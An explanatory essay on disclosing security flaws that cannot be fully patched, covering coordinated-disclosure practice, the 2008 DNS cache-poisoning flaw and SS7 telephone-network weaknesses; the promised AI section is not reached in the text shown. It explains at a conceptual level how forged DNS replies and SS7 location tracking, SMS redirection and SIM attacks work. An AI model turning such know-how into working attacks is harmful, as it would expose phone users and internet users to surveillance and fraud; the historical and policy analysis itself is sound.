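# Disclosing flaws that cannot be fully patched, from DNS and Spectre to AI capabilities

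## How security flaws are disclosed, and what changes when no patch can remove them

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not intend. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can repair a flaw about it before telling the public. The practice developed for ordinary software, whose maker can usually write a patch (an update that repairs the program) within weeks or months. Some flaws cannot be repaired this way because they lie in the design of chips already in use or in a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that thousands of organisations share.

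Four examples are well known. One is a flaw, made public in 2008, in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses. The others are the weaknesses of SS7, the signalling system that telephone networks use to set up calls and deliver texts; Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips; and Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of processor flaws. AI developers now face a related problem, because dangerous abilities remain in a trained model whatever restrictions are placed around it.

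### The five phases and the people in them

In the early years of computer security, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result, according to an Aspen Digital essay proposing rules for AI models similar to those for security flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, began to act as a go-between. In *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Art Manion (2018) drew on CERT/CC's experience to divide the disclosure process into five phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation and public awareness.

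In the discovery phase, a finder, who may be an academic, a hobbyist or an employee of another company, identifies the flaw. In the reporting phase, the finder tells the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product. A finder who cannot reach the vendor, or who sees that the flaw affects many vendors, can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes reports between the parties. During validation, the vendor or the coordinator checks that the report is accurate, estimates the harm and ranks the flaw's priority against others. During remediation, the vendor prepares and tests an update, the finder often confirms that it works, and the parties agree when to publish. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. In the last phase, the vendor, the finder and the coordinator publish advisories that explain what the flaw is and what to do about it.

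Deployers, the organisations that run the product, must then install the update. They include hospitals, banks and internet providers. A cloud company that writes its own software is both vendor and deployer. Manion's scheme has no separate phase for deployment, though he counted the process as finished only when updates were in wide use. CERT/CC's current guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adds it as a sixth phase. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, likewise argued that a flaw is fixed for individual users only once they have downloaded and installed the update.

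The handling of a flaw in graphics processors shows how long it can take to coordinate disclosure among many vendors. According to *LeftoverLocals* (2024), CERT/CC acknowledged the report from the security firm Trail of Bits on 11 September 2023, began contacting chip makers, and tentatively set publication for 11 December. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within four days, and NVIDIA confirmed on 29 September that its products did not have the flaw. Other vendors wanted more time, so in November Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024. Apple engaged with the finders only three days before that date. Manion considered cases with one finder and one vendor "largely a solved problem", but he called cases with many vendors, like this one, unsolved.

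CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes two older alternatives to coordinated disclosure. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, often including working attack code, and may give the vendor no warning. The main argument for it is that users learn the full extent of their exposure, can protect themselves and can demand a fix. Under no disclosure, the finder or vendor keeps the flaw secret indefinitely, hoping attackers never find it. Vendors may also stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. Nobody has good data on how well secrecy works, because flaws that stay secret leave no public record.

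### A bargain that assumes a patch

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for a time so that the vendor can write a patch. Finders and coordinators set deadlines to keep vendors from delaying. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Luening (2000) reported for CNET that CERT/CC had not previously disclosed such flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) gives vendors 90 days to ship a patch. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, and if they do not, it publishes at the deadline.

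Project Zero adopted a disclosure deadline out of frustration. Its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months while some never came. The team uses "coordinated disclosure" only for that older arrangement, but CERT/CC also applies the term to processes with a deadline, and that broader sense is now more useful. Results under the deadline have been good. Of 2,131 flaws that the team had reported under a 90-day deadline and counted as open or fixed in July 2025, it had published 95 with no patch available to users. Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a Windows flaw that Microsoft repaired eight days after receiving the report in October 2026.

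People disagree about what should happen to the remainder. Manion told the Senate that announcing a problem without providing a defence gives attackers an advantage. Project Zero maintains that publishing a small number of unpatched flaws makes almost no difference to attackers in the short term. It argues that the typical report describes one step in a longer attack, so an attacker still has much work to do, and anyone skilled enough to do it could probably have managed without the report. It adds that the patch usually arrives soon after the missed deadline.

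That last reason no longer applies when no patch is coming. The team also lists design flaws among the published weaknesses that attackers do find worth waiting for, because they take little further work to exploit, and flaws that no patch can remove are very often design flaws. Project Zero's record therefore supports deadlines for flaws that can be patched, which make up nearly all of it, but it is weak evidence about flaws that will stay open for years. Manion's worry has more force for those flaws.

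The deadline is also less useful in these cases, because it is meant to hurry the vendor, and a vendor that cannot fix the flaw gains nothing from being hurried. CERT/CC and Project Zero have mostly responded by allowing more time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows its 45-day deadline to be extended for threats that need "hard changes", such as changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Project Zero applies its 90-day deadline to hardware as well as software, but it reports ten extensions among 2,103 cases, and the longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown. An extension is sensible when a repair is slow, but it only postpones the same choice when no repair is coming.

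CERT/CC gives two reasons not to keep a flaw quiet while no patch exists. It says that other people routinely find and publish flaws anyway, often with working attacks, and that finders without an orderly route to publication tend to go public to force the vendor to act. The first reason holds for any flaw, but the second depends on a vendor that could act under pressure.

### Complete fixes and mitigations

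A complete fix removes the flaw from the system. A mitigation makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves it in place, so an attacker who gets past the mitigation will still find the flaw there.

Heartbleed, a software bug that became public in April 2014, is an example of a flaw with a complete fix. It was in OpenSSL, a free code library that a large share of websites and email services used to encrypt their traffic. The bug was serious and fairly easy to exploit, but the remedy was simple. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how the developers updated the library and other vendors built the new version into their products. CERT/CC describes the general process as isolating the faulty code, changing it to remove the flaw, testing the result, and packaging and distributing it. Installing the corrected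 OpenSSL removed the Heartbleed flaw from a server, but servers remained exposed until their owners installed it, which can take years.

A deployer can mitigate a flaw by switching off the feature that contains it, changing a setting, or placing a filter in front of the weak component. Other mitigations arrive as ordinary software updates, which often causes confusion because the word "patch" covers both mitigations and updates that remove a flaw. The updates that vendors issued for Spectre and Meltdown looked to users like any other security update, but CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) describes them as mitigating the attacks, often with some loss of speed.

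The standard advice, given by CERT/CC, is to treat a mitigation as "at best" a temporary solution until the vendor finishes the real repair. This is good advice for a bug like Heartbleed, which a patch can remove. When a flaw has no complete fix, the mitigation is the only protection, so its limitations matter for disclosure. Technical details stay useful to attackers after the update, because the weakness is still present and a later researcher may find a way around the protection. Deployers also have to accept the mitigation's drawbacks for as long as they use it, which gives some of them a reason to leave it off.

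### Three reasons why a flaw resists repair

Some flaws cannot be fully patched because they are in hardware, and a vendor cannot rewire chips by sending out new code. Bellay, Forte and colleagues, in *Hardware Vulnerability Description, Sharing and Reporting*, point out that system updates are inadequate against such flaws because hardware is the lowest layer of a computer, beneath all the software. The repair has to wait until owners replace the part, and CERT/CC conceded in its note on Spectre and Meltdown that replacing processors in working systems was "not practical".

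Even mitigations for hardware flaws are slow to reach users. A chip maker usually can't send updates directly to the people who use its chips, so the updates go through computer manufacturers, operating-system vendors or cloud companies, each of which first tests them on its own products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law attributes the longer timetables to this complexity. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), however, argues that vendors have strong incentives to delay and to play down the risk. It contrasts software repairs, which typically take 90 days or less, with a later family of processor flaws that Intel knew about for over a year before publication. Both explanations can apply to the same case, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of a long embargo each accounts for.

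A second obstacle arises when many independent parties must change a shared protocol. When the same flaw appears in many separate products, each vendor can protect its customers by fixing its own product. A protocol, however, works only because all sides follow the same rules, so an operator that adopts safer rules must still exchange messages with operators that have not. If it rejects the old kind of message, it cuts itself off from them. Early adopters bear the burden of the change while much of the benefit depends on everyone else, and often no single body has the power to order the change.

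In other cases the flaw comes from a feature that people want. Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and carry them out in advance. This speculative execution makes computers faster, but it is also what Spectre exploits. Removing the flaw would mean giving up some of that speed. An engineer may know how to disable the feature, but few customers would accept the result. Even the partial measures of 2018 slowed busy servers enough that Manion thought some owners might have to buy more of them. He advised users to consider carefully whether they needed the updates, which was unusual advice for a security patch but reasonable given the slowdown.

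These reasons often combine. The DNS flaw came mainly from a shared protocol, but CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) also attributes it partly to common DNS software, which vendors could improve on their own. SS7 is also a shared protocol, and its weaknesses are tied to a feature customers want, because phones work abroad only if networks accept one another's messages. Rowhammer is a hardware flaw caused largely by a desirable feature, the close packing of memory cells that makes large memories cheap. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in hardware that owners would have to replace, and they arise from design features that provide the speed buyers had paid for.

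Bellay and colleagues observe that people who know of such a flaw are often afraid to share it because it is so hard to patch. The fear is understandable, since publication informs attackers as well as defenders, and the defenders may be able to do little in response. But silence is also risky, because deployers who have never heard of a flaw cannot take even partial precautions, and somebody else may find it in the meantime. With an ordinary bug, the arrival of the patch largely settles when to speak. When the patch is late, partial or impossible, finders and vendors have to decide on other grounds whom to tell, how much to tell them and how long to wait.

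## The 2008 DNS flaw: a partial fix first, the details later

When someone types a web address, their computer requests the matching numerical address from a resolver, a DNS server usually run by an internet provider or an employer. If the resolver does not have the answer, it queries the authoritative servers, which hold the official records for each domain. It then returns the answer and keeps a copy in its cache, a temporary store, to use for later requests. Each record carries a time limit, often of several days, after which the resolver discards the copy.

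Cache poisoning means getting a resolver to store a false answer. Everyone who relies on that resolver may then reach the attacker's machine instead of their bank or mail server, even though nothing is wrong with their own computers. In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to do this in seconds. The flaw was in the protocol, so no vendor could remove it alone. The vendors released a mitigation together in July and planned to keep the details secret for another month.

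### Guessing a number between 0 and 65,535

An ordinary DNS reply carries no signature, so a resolver puts a query number in each question and accepts only a reply that repeats it. The number has 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible values. An attacker who cannot see the question can send a batch of forged replies, each with a different number, and hope that one matches before the genuine reply arrives. Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications*, put the average wait for the genuine reply at about 100 milliseconds.

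Engineers had known about this weakness for years. The day after the July announcement, Steven Bellovin reminded a network operators' mailing list that Paul Vixie had described it at a conference in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". It had caused little trouble because the resolver cached the genuine reply once it arrived, so an attacker who failed had to wait until the record expired to try again.

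Kaminsky found a way to start a new attempt immediately after a failed one. A single success could also give the attacker control over the answers for a whole domain. According to Dagon and colleagues, this cut the time an attack needed from weeks to "mere seconds".

Some invented rates show the size of the change. Suppose an attacker sends 100 forged replies in each attempt. The chance that one of them matches is 100 in 65,536, or about 1 in 655, so success takes an average of 655 attempts, or about 65,500 forged replies. If the record stays in the cache for a day and the attacker gets one attempt each time it expires, the average wait is nearly two years. At ten attempts a second, it is about 65 seconds. CERT/CC gives a lower average of 32,768 guesses, which is correct if the number stays the same while the attacker tries each possibility. Here the resolver picks a new number for each question,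 so failed attempts don't narrow the possibilities.

The patch gave attackers a second number to guess. Every question leaves the resolver through a numbered port, and the reply must come back to the same port. Many resolvers picked one port when they started and kept using it, so an attacker could find out which it was. Patched resolvers chose a port at random for each question. Some ports are reserved, which leaves about 64,000, and a forged reply now had to match both numbers. The average time to success is:

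(query numbers × ports) ÷ (forged replies per attempt × attempts per second)

| Invented case, with 100 forged replies per attempt | Combinations to guess | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt a day, known port | 65,536 | about 655 days |
| Ten attempts a second, known port | 65,536 | about 65 seconds |
| Ten attempts a second, random port | about 4.2 billion | about 48 days |

### Why random ports were only a mitigation

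A patched resolver still accepts any reply with the right numbers, so the flaw remains, and an attacker who can send replies faster needs less time to exploit it. Greco (2008), in *Re: Paul Vixie*, a message to the network operators' list, objected that the patch only made an attack 64,000 times less likely to succeed. He pointed out that a criminal with many hijacked computers would be content with one success a month, and that networks would keep getting faster.

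In August a Russian physicist, Evgeniy Polyakov, confirmed that the patch could be beaten. He poisoned a patched server in ten hours with two desktop computers and a very fast connection, according to Slashdot's *BIND Still Susceptible To DNS Cache Poisoning*. People had expected this to take about a week. Vixie (2008), in *Re: DNS attacks evolve*, replied that theory had predicted such a result. He considered an attack severe if it took 11 seconds at 10 megabits per second, as it did before the patch, but not if it took ten hours at 1,000 megabits per second. If both attacks filled their connections, the second used more than 300,000 times as much data.

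An attack on that scale is also hard to hide. Weimer (2008), in *DNS vulnerability CVE-2008-1447/VU#800113*, told other security teams on the day of the release that the operator of an unpatched resolver would notice only wrong data in its cache. An attacker would have to send a patched resolver billions of packets, which would show up as a flood lasting several hours. That gives a well-staffed internet provider time to respond, but Greco doubted that it would help a university or company with nobody watching its servers at night.

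The complete fix was DNSSEC, a set of DNS extensions that let a domain's owner sign its records with a private key. A resolver checks the signatures against a public key, which the level above in the DNS hierarchy vouches for, and so on up to the root. A forged reply fails this check even if the attacker has guessed every number. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND, the leading DNS server program, called DNSSEC "the only full solution" in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), but conceded in the same note that immediate deployment was not realistic. DNSSEC requires changes by both domain owners and resolver operators, whereas random ports require a change only to the resolver.

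### Fifteen weeks of private work

Vixie, the founder of ISC, was one of the first people Kaminsky told. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* reports that Kaminsky needed 20 seconds to explain the flaw by telephone and another 20 to answer Vixie's objections. Vixie then asked him never to repeat the explanation over an unsecured mobile phone.

*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by an analyst at CERT, tentatively dates the discovery to February. A small group, including CERT, heard about it on 19 March. On 31 March engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters, where Kaminsky described the flaw in detail and the group discussed a remedy. Representatives of 16 vendors attended, according to a press commentary filed as an exhibit in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al.* They agreed to release their patches on the same day. If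 one vendor had released its patch first, attackers could have studied it while other vendors' customers had nothing to install.

CERT then had to find everybody else who wrote DNS software. It first sent a survey asking who had their own implementation, without giving details. A second message explained the flaw and the schedule. CERT contacted roughly 150 vendors in all, and its public note shows that it notified them in stages: Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu on 21 April, Cisco on 1 May, Apple on 5 May and Gentoo, which makes a Linux system, on 6 June. Even with this warning, some vendors misjudged whether they were affected. Force10 Networks first reported that its products were unaffected and later changed their status to vulnerable.

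Vixie explained the choice of whom to tell first in the comments under *Not a Guessing Game*, his public defence of the plan on CircleID. A few patches from large vendors would protect a great many users, he wrote, and the organisers knew those vendors personally. Makers of home routers mostly told him that they would try, but that their customers never installed updates. The wider group seems to have had no contract requiring secrecy. Weimer said he was under a "socially enforced NDA", meaning a non-disclosure agreement backed only by his colleagues' disapproval.

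The fix also had to avoid revealing the flaw, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Random ports were well suited to this. According to Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had built them into his own DNS program, released in 2000, as general protection against forged replies. Someone studying the patch could therefore learn that vendors were worried about forgery, which was no secret, but very little about how Kaminsky had made forgery so fast.

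NLnet Labs, whose resolver Unbound already used random ports, went further. Its *Unbound 1.0.2 Patch Announcement* (2008) explains that the company held back additional defences until after Kaminsky's August talk because reverse engineering them might have revealed variants of the attack. Unbound users went without those defences for a month to keep users of other products safer.

Some evidence suggests that the disguise worked for a while. The security researcher Dave Aitel tried to work backwards from the patch in a note that appears with Vixie's reply in *Paul Vixie's response* (Aitel, 2008). He concluded that the attack must depend on predicting query numbers from flaws in how resolvers generated them, but Kaminsky's attack needed no such flaw.

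### The leak, thirteen days after the patches

On 8 July the vendors released their patches and CERT/CC published its note. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public before he presented the details at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas in early August. On 9 July he briefed some sceptical colleagues in confidence, according to a timeline kept by DNS-OARC, a group of DNS operators and researchers.

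Halvar Flake, a specialist in reverse engineering, supported the rest of Kaminsky's handling but argued in *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008) that a ban on discussion gave nobody more time. He reasoned that a talented criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter of the time an average researcher would take to work out the flaw. Without public guesses, defenders could not know how long they had, and might believe they had a month when they had a day. On 21 July he offered his own guess, though he had done almost no work on network protocols, had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text, and expected to be wrong.

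Flake's guess was close enough. The same day, Matasano, a security company that had been given the details in confidence, confirmed on its blog that he had worked out the flaw on his own. Prince (2008), in *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally*, reports that the company soon removed the post and that its researcher Thomas Ptacek apologised, saying it had gone up in error. Copies had already spread, and attackers could learn from them which of many guesses to pursue.

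Working attack code appeared on 23 July in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing attacks, and more followed the next day. On 30 July news broke that attackers had poisoned a server belonging to AT&T. According to DNS-OARC, one of the victims had written the first published attack code. Faber also lists an attack on a Chinese internet provider on 21 August.

The share of servers that had the mitigation by the time of the leak varied with the group measured. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, had unusually good data because they worked for Austria's emergency response team, which belonged to the registry that runs the country's .at domain. They could see which port each resolver used when it queried a .at server in Vienna. By 21 July, more than two thirds of Austria's resolvers remained unpatched. Users were somewhat better protected, with about half of all queries coming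 from unpatched resolvers, because several of the largest providers had acted.

Other measurements from July are broadly similar. Faber found that 70 per cent of the home computers he monitored were vulnerable at the start and 47 per cent after the first weekend. In a separate group of servers, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start, and the share fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and eight in each week after that. VentureBeat reported that 86 per cent of visitors to Kaminsky's test page were unprotected just after the announcement, and more than half just after the leak. People who visit such a page are likely to be more worried than most, so the unprotected share across the whole internet may have been higher.

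Losing two and a half weeks therefore did harm. Faber, whose organisation had coordinated the disclosure, concluded that the planned month would have been long enough and that the leak let attacks begin before patching was complete. But in his own data a quarter of the monitored servers were still vulnerable after a month, so the first claim needs qualifying. At Black Hat, Kaminsky said that 70 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies had patched their mail servers (Jackson, 2008, *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*). In November, a survey by The Measurement Factory found that about one DNS server in four still lacked random ports (Prince, 2008, *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds*).

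The least careful operators did worse. Dagon and colleagues tested 0.9 million open resolvers, which answer questions from anyone on the internet, and found that 57 per cent still used a single port. They also found that successful poisonings of popular domains rose markedly after the attack tools came out. They could not prove that each case used Kaminsky's method, but many attackers had left the default addresses in the public tools unchanged.

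It is harder to say whether criminals knew of the flaw before the leak. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, thought it had "undoubtedly" reached them because too many people knew. He also saw no reason to assume that Kaminsky had been the first to find it. Faber monitored underground chat channels and found only a bored reply to the July announcement and, after 21 July, links to the leaked post. This is weak evidence that the embargo held, since skilled attackers may not have used those channels, but Schneier offered no evidence that it failed.

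### Patching on trust

Between 8 and 21 July, operators had to decide how urgently to change a central part of their networks without knowing what the change was for. In *Re: Speculation*, Bejtlich (2008) complained that people who advise managers "cannot tell our executives 'trust Dan'". These advisers had to weigh costs against benefits, and he welcomed public guesses about the flaw because they gave him some information to use.

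This approach had drawbacks. ISC warned that its patch would noticeably slow resolvers handling 10,000 or more questions a second. In the same notice, it offered beta (pre-release) versions that largely avoided the slowdown, but improved patches for the regular versions came only at the start of August. In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Kaminsky on the net-shaking DNS bug* (2008), Kaminsky acknowledged that some operators could not get the staff or money to patch without knowing what the bug was. He also mentioned a warning from Verizon Business that the greatest short-term risk came from the patch itself.

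The patch also had a gap that the private group had apparently not prepared for. Many networks sit behind a device that performs network address translation (NAT), which lets several computers share one internet address. These devices often replace the port numbers on outgoing messages, sometimes with predictable ones, which undoes the patch's protection. Outsiders reported the problem within a day or two of the release, and Faber later estimated that it affected 5 to 10 per cent of systems. A larger group of testers would probably have found the problem before July, but would also have made a leak more likely.

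In a second message, titled *Re: Speculation*, Vixie (2008) replied to Bejtlich by asking whether he would have preferred full publication on the first day, when attackers would have had the method before anyone could patch. Vixie also denied that operators had only Kaminsky's word, saying that a group of respected DNS engineers had heard the details, reacted with alarm and endorsed the warning under their own names. He had given Aitel the names of nine people or organisations who could vouch for it, adding that "sooner or later you've got to pick somebody to trust".

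Events mostly support Vixie on the timing. Attack code appeared two days after publication, and publishing everything on 8 July would have exposed the 86 per cent of Kaminsky's visitors who had no protection. His reply deals less well with Bejtlich's actual difficulty. A list of experts can establish that a flaw is serious, but an operator also needs to know which of its systems are exposed and what happens if it waits a week. Secrecy also made it difficult to answer people who called the flaw old news. Vixie complained that every blogger who wrote this persuaded more universities, companies and internet providers not to patch.

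But the lack of detail was probably not the main reason for slow patching. If it had been, patching should have sped up sharply after 21 July, when anyone could read how the attack worked, but Faber describes steady weekly progress among the servers he watched. His sample was limited, but it suggests that ordinary delays in testing and scheduling mattered more than doubts about Kaminsky.

### The mitigation since 2008

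Greco also argued that the vendors had wasted a rare moment of attention. They could have used it to demand a signed root, on which the rest of DNSSEC depends. Instead, he expected many operators to believe they were safe and respond more slowly to the next alarm. Vixie also wanted a signed root but did not think anyone could get one in time.

A signed root would not have stopped the attack that summer anyway. In the comments on Vixie's article, David Conrad, who defended the record of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names, counted only four signed top-level domains, those of Sweden, Puerto Rico, Brazil and Bulgaria. Very few resolvers checked signatures. When a check failed, most users would see what looked like a network fault and call their provider, which would be tempted to turn DNSSEC off.

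The alarm led to some progress on DNSSEC. On 22 August 2008 the US government ordered its agencies to deploy it by December 2009, according to the event log of Japan Vulnerability Notes, and the DNS root zone has been signed since July 2010. Adoption elsewhere has been slow. Most names under .com are still unsigned, and many resolvers do not check signatures. For an unsigned domain, random query numbers and ports remain an important defence against forged replies.

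Researchers later found ways round that defence. In 2020 a team at the University of California, Riverside, and Tsinghua University published SAD DNS, an attack that used a side effect of how operating systems limit error messages to discover which port a resolver was using. The defence relies on making an attacker guess the port and the query number together, which gives about 4.2 billion combinations. An attacker who can find the port first has to search only about 64,000 ports and then 65,536 query numbers. Linux developers responded by making the limit on error messages less predictable.

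In October 2025 ISC disclosed that BIND's random-number generator was weak enough, in some circumstances, for an attacker to predict both the port and the query number. A separate flaw, also disclosed then, let BIND accept some records it had not requested. Both were ordinary software bugs that ISC could fix with an update. But the 2008 mitigation depends on good random numbers, so a bug in one program was enough to expose the old protocol flaw again on the servers that ran it.

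## SS7: public demonstrations of a flaw no single company can repair

An internet provider that installed the 2008 DNS patch gained most of its protection at once, whatever other providers did. Telephone operators depend more on one another because their networks exchange instructions through SS7 (Signalling System No. 7), a family of protocols that dates from the 1980s. An SS7 message carries no proof of who sent it, so someone with access to the system can locate a phone or redirect its texts. Researchers have publicly demonstrated such attacks since 2008, but no operator can remove the flaw alone.

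### Why operators believe one another's messages

In *SS7*, his slides for a December 2014 conference talk, the German security researcher Tobias Engel traced the flaw to the telephone industry as it was when engineers designed the system. There were few telephone companies, all state-controlled or very large, and they trusted one another. The designers therefore included no authentication, which would check that a message really comes from the network it names. Standards bodies added new protocols for mobile phones in the 1990s and 2000s, again without authentication.

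Roaming depends on this trust. Each mobile operator keeps a register of which network is serving each of its customers. When a German customer lands in France, the French network notifies the register in Germany that the phone has arrived. The register stores the new location and sends the French network a copy of the customer's settings, and calls and texts then go there. But the register has no reliable way to check the notice. An attacker can claim that the phone has arrived on a network he controls, and the customer's texts will go to that network instead.

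Tracking and eavesdropping also use functions that the telephone service needs. To connect a call, a network must identify the cell tower nearest to the phone, and in a city the tower's position can reveal which street the owner is on. A home network may also have a foreign network contact it before connecting a customer's calls, for example to add a missing country code. An attacker who impersonates the home network can route the call through a recorder while the two people talk as usual.

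The lack of authentication matters more because outsiders can also send messages. According to Engel, by 2014 some operators and roaming companies were selling access for a few hundred euros a month, and others had left equipment unprotected on the internet. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), an investigation for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, adds that companies selling bulk texting or number lookups also connect to the system. These companies send queries for their customers, which gives the customers indirect access.

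Operators could in principle add authentication, but more than a thousand of them would have to do it, and any operator that required it before the others did would cut off its own roaming customers.

### What filters can stop

An operator can place a filter, often called a signalling firewall, where its network meets others. The easiest messages to reject are those meant for use within a single network, which a foreign operator has no reason to send. Engel described a German operator that began rejecting all of them and adopted a safer way of handling incoming texts. Together, these changes almost eliminated the simple form of tracking, and attack traffic fell by more than 80 per cent.

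That figure somewhat overstates the drop in hostile activity, because part of the lost traffic came from misconfigured networks. A shipping company had been using the queries to track its vehicles, and a firm that sent login codes for banks had been using them to check whether a customer's SIM card had recently changed. Some attacks continued, though they now required information from other sources or repeated guessing.

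Messages that foreign networks legitimately send about roaming customers are harder to filter, because a notice that a customer has arrived in France may well be true. The home operator can check whether the notice is plausible, for example by comparing it with the phone's location a few minutes earlier, but a plausible notice can still be false. A filter at home also protects customers less while they are abroad, because the foreign network can respond to requests for their location. Engel found that most networks accepted such requests from anywhere.

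Fourth-generation (4G) networks use a newer protocol, Diameter, as do most 5G networks when customers roam. Diameter supports encryption and authentication between operators, but Miller and Lange report that operators have largely failed to use these protections and still trust one another's messages. A roaming phone may register with 3G and 4G networks at the same time so that service continues when one is unavailable. An attacker who fails with one protocol can therefore try the other. Engel warned in 2014 that Diameter had kept much of SS7's design, including flaws, and he expected SS7 itself to stay in use for about 20 more years.

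### From a conference stage to bank accounts

Engel first demonstrated SS7 tracking in December 2008 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Germany. With only a phone number, he could identify the switching centre that served the phone, which gave a rough location such as a city. By his second talk, in 2014, many networks rejected the most direct location query from outsiders. He showed that a tracker could instead query the network serving the phone. He and his colleagues had used this method to track volunteers once an hour for about two weeks.

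Commercial phone-tracking companies already claimed by then to cover about 70 per cent of the world's mobile customers, so the talk was news mainly to the public.

At the same conference Karsten Nohl, another German researcher, showed how SS7 could help an eavesdropper decrypt mobile calls. He also released an Android app that warned users of some attacks. German operators tightened their filters around this time, though not only because of the publicity, since Engel's slides already included the results of one operator's filtering. In April 2016 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast another demonstration. Nohl's team in Berlin was given only the phone number of Ted Lieu, a US congressman who had agreed to take part, and recorded calls he made.

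In his 2014 slides, Engel also warned banks about sending codes by text. Many German banks texted customers a one-time code to confirm a transfer, and an attacker who intercepted the code could move the money to his own account. In May 2017 the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that criminals had done this to some of its German customers in January. The thieves had first stolen the victims' banking passwords, then used a foreign operator's network to redirect the texts.

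More than two years had passed since Engel's warning. The thieves may have learned the method from the 2014 talks or from the existing trade in tracking services. Either way, the filters had not protected these customers, and their banks still relied on the texts.

### The American dispute of 2024

In March 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on how to prevent location tracking through SS7 and Diameter. One reply came from Kevin Briggs, the senior telecommunications adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). 404 Media reported that he had apparently written without his agency's approval.

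Senator Ron Wyden's April 2025 statement, *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*, quotes Briggs as describing "numerous incidents of successful, unauthorized attempts" to obtain the locations of phone users in the United States. Some were as recent as 2022, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Briggs also wrote that he had seen apparently reliable information about attackers monitoring calls and texts, delivering spyware and trying to influence American voters by text message. IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024) reports his claim that American operators had leased SS7 addresses to foreign organisations.

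CTIA, the industry's lobbying group, replied that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had not detected such incidents. This denial applied only from a certain point onwards, and an operator may fail to detect a successful SS7 attack because it can look like an ordinary roaming query. Briggs and the companies could therefore both have been telling the truth. His account deserves more weight because he had access to government reports and took a professional risk by speaking, but some of his information was not public, so outsiders could not check it.

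### Two tracking campaigns

Miller and Lange later published evidence from actual signalling traffic. They used logs from the signalling firewall vendor Cellusys, data from three other telecommunications companies, and routing records. They compared the network names in suspicious messages with the routes the messages had taken, and grouped messages with the same technical peculiarities.

During the first campaign, on 25 November 2024, the tracker tried to locate a well-known company executive who was a customer of a Middle Eastern operator. The operator's firewall blocked the first SS7 queries. The tracker switched to Diameter, failed 25 times, went back to SS7, paused for two hours, then tried Diameter again with a message that combined the names of a Thai and a Chinese operator. In about four hours, the tracker used the identities of eleven operators in nine countries.

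Older records linked the same group to more than 500 tracking attempts since November 2022, against customers of operators in countries including Norway, Bangladesh and South Africa. The total is the number of attempts, not of people targeted or successful attempts, and a single operation can involve dozens of messages. It probably excludes much of the activity against networks that had no firewall to record it.

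In the second campaign, on 11 February 2025, the tracker sent an ordinary SS7 query, then a text addressed to the SIM card instead of its owner. Hidden instructions in the text would have made the card collect the identity of the nearest cell tower and send it back without showing anything on the screen. The firewall blocked the text, so the tracker moved to Diameter. The security company ENEA had described this kind of SIM attack in 2019, calling it Simjacker, and trackers were still trying it more than five years later.

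Miller and Lange do not name the people behind either campaign, but they think the most likely explanation is a commercial surveillance company working for governments. The messages carried identities or passed through equipment associated with 019Mobile in Israel, Tango Networks UK and Airtel Jersey. That does not prove these operators took part, because a tracker can lease or forge an operator's identity. Miller and Lange do not believe 019Mobile conducted the attacks. For five of the ten SS7 addresses they checked, the traffic had entered the system through a different carrier from the one the operator had registered, which suggests an outsider was involved.

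This uncertainty weakens the pressure of publicity, because an operator named in the logs can plausibly blame somebody else. Regulators can restrict access without establishing who sent each message. In April 2025, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, banned operators from leasing out SS7 addresses and gave existing users time to leave. The ban makes it harder to buy access to the system this way, but it doesn't change the protocol.

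### The report that CISA withheld

In June 2022, CISA had an unclassified report by outside experts on these weaknesses. Wyden calls it "U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022", and the agency marked it "For Official Use Only". Wyden began asking for its release in July 2022. In the autumn of 2023, CISA let his staff read the report at its office but refused to give Congress copies. In a phone call in February 2024, Wyden asked the agency's director, Jen Easterly, to publish it, and two days later he wrote to President Biden to complain.

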